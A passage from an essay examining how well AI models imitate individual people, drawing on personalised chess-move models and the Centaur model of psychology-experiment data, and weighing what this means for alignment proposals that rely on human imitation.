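These few points were enough to identify individual players. The researchers took 100 games by one of 400 players, ran all 400 personal models on them, and picked the model that guessed the most moves. It belonged to the right player 98% of the time. When they used only serious mistakes, the figure rose to 99%, so the models had learned how each player tends to go wrong. With only ten games and the openings left out, the method often picked the wrong player. When the researchers also left out the next stage of the game, it was right only 11% of the time.

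Small differences add up over thousands of decisions, so a judge might mistake a copy for the player in a short test but not in a long one. A Turing test that lasts a few minutes can therefore provide little evidence about a copy that will work for years. It also measures only the differences the judge can notice, which was Yudkowsky's objection to it as a measure of closeness.

Newer methods need less data. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) starts from models of players with many recorded games and finds those a new player most resembles. With 20 games by the new player, it gained about 1.9 percentage points. This learns a player's style efficiently, but most of the resulting copy comes from other people's data. If developers wanted to copy someone because that person was unusually trustworthy, a small sample would probably miss the rare decisions that set the person apart, and the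 method would fill the gap with the behaviour of similar people.

The nearest thing to a test of Yudkowsky's Shusaku example is a study of 16 leading chess players of the twentieth century, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) found that Maia-2, serving as a model of strong players in general, matched 45.0% of their moves. Training it on each player's games raised this only to 45.5%, although any good engine can beat all 16. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues had also failed to get their usual gains with grandmasters. They suspected that the best players are hard for such models to imitate because those players choose nearly optimal moves, which ordinary engines are built to find.

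Sogliuzzo and colleagues then let the trained program search ahead before moving. It matched far fewer of the player's moves, only 26.3%, but its overall pattern of moves became more like the player's. To compare the patterns, they placed each move on a simplified map and measured how differently the program's moves and the player's were spread across it. Search reduced this difference from 0.141 to 0.101, where zero means identical. Two sets of a player's own games differed by 0.046.

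The same change made the program a much worse copy by one measure and a better one by the other. The researchers warned that search and the simplified map may smooth out differences without capturing anyone's style. Until somebody resolves this, the meaning of "closer to Kasparov" depends on the measure, even though chess has fixed rules and there is a complete record of his moves.

### Copying people in psychology experiments

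Centaur is an attempt to imitate people in general across many tasks. Marcel Binz and colleagues described it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Nature, 2025). They further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on written records of psychology experiments. According to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, the records contain more than ten million decisions by over 60,000 participants in 160 experiments, on subjects from risk-taking to moral dilemmas.

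Centaur predicted people's individual responses better than existing psychological models in 159 of the 160 experiments. One test used four economic games in which participants had to predict what another player would do. Centaur predicted the choices of human players correctly 64% of the time, but those of artificial players with matching statistics only 35% of the time. The people in the original study were also better at predicting human players than artificial ones.

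In other cases, Centaur outperforms the people it is meant to imitate. Science (2025) reported critics' complaints that it can recall too many digits and has superhuman reaction times. Centaur started as a language model with an excellent memory for the text in its context, and training on human responses evidently didn't teach it to forget as people do. Yudkowsky expected an imitator to have abilities beyond its target's, and here those abilities seem to make the imitation less accurate.

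Most of the other criticism concerns whether Centaur explains the mind. *Centaur: A model without a theory* praises the collection of experiments as a resource but objects that the model provides no theory. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, and would probably do well on any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not people produced them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns about Centaur, whose makers take its success at reproducing behaviour as a sign that it works somewhat as the mind does.

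This objection does not by itself count against a plan that relies on exact imitation, because two policies with the same outputs are the same policy. It matters once the imitation is inexact and has to work in new situations. A model that has learned why people choose as they do may predict what they will do in circumstances nobody has recorded, but one that has learned only the regularities of 160 experiments has no such basis. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports on a later study suggesting that Centaur was just very good at memorising patterns. If that is right, Centaur's results are weak evidence of how well a model would imitate people in the strange situations in which Christiano would use a copy, such as working among thousands of duplicates.

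### Superior skill and close imitation

The order of events in chess fits Yudkowsky's claim that superior skill comes before close imitation. Machines were clearly better than any human by 2005, but the first program to match more than half of people's moves appeared 15 years later. That program matched 51.6% of moves, and the best program in 2026 matched 57.1% on the same test positions. AI has improved much faster at mathematics. The best AI score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, was about 5% in July 2025, and QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%.

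These percentages aren't on the same scale, because the highest possible score is 100% on FrontierMath but unknown, and well below 100%, for predicting human chess moves. The delay in chess may also be partly because programmers spent decades competing to win games, and few tried to predict amateurs' moves. The stronger evidence comes from two similar networks, each trained on 12 million games. One reached superhuman play, while the other, trained to predict people's moves, is still wrong about nearly half of them.

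Yudkowsky also inferred that a machine able to imitate a person closely would have to be extremely intelligent. The chess programs don't support this for rough imitations. Tarun Kumar S trained Otter for a month on a single inexpensive graphics processor, and it predicts people far better than Stockfish did in the 2020 tests. Monroe and colleagues used one design both to imitate people and to play strong chess. The version trained on human games became Maia-3, which is not a dangerous player. Training the same design on Leela's games added more than 100 rating points to Leela's strength, and Leela went on to beat Stockfish in several tournaments. But Yudkowsky was talking about imitation good enough to pass a strict test, and none of these programs has come close to that, so his inference remains untested.

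Unlike chess programs, language models began with rough imitation of people. They then gained superhuman skill at some tasks through reinforcement learning, but they still can't closely imitate a particular person. This is bad for a plan that needs close imitation before anyone builds something more dangerous. It is less of a problem for Christiano's plan, which can start with rough copies, provided that their errors are harmless.

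None of these studies measured whether a copy is as trustworthy as the person it imitates. Playing chess gives no opportunity to betray someone's trust, and a participant's answer to a moral dilemma in a laboratory doesn't show what that person would do with a real opportunity to steal. Move-matching would also miss rare failures. If Maia-3 played a move that no human would play once in every 1,000 moves, its accuracy would change by less than the margin of error that Monroe and colleagues report.
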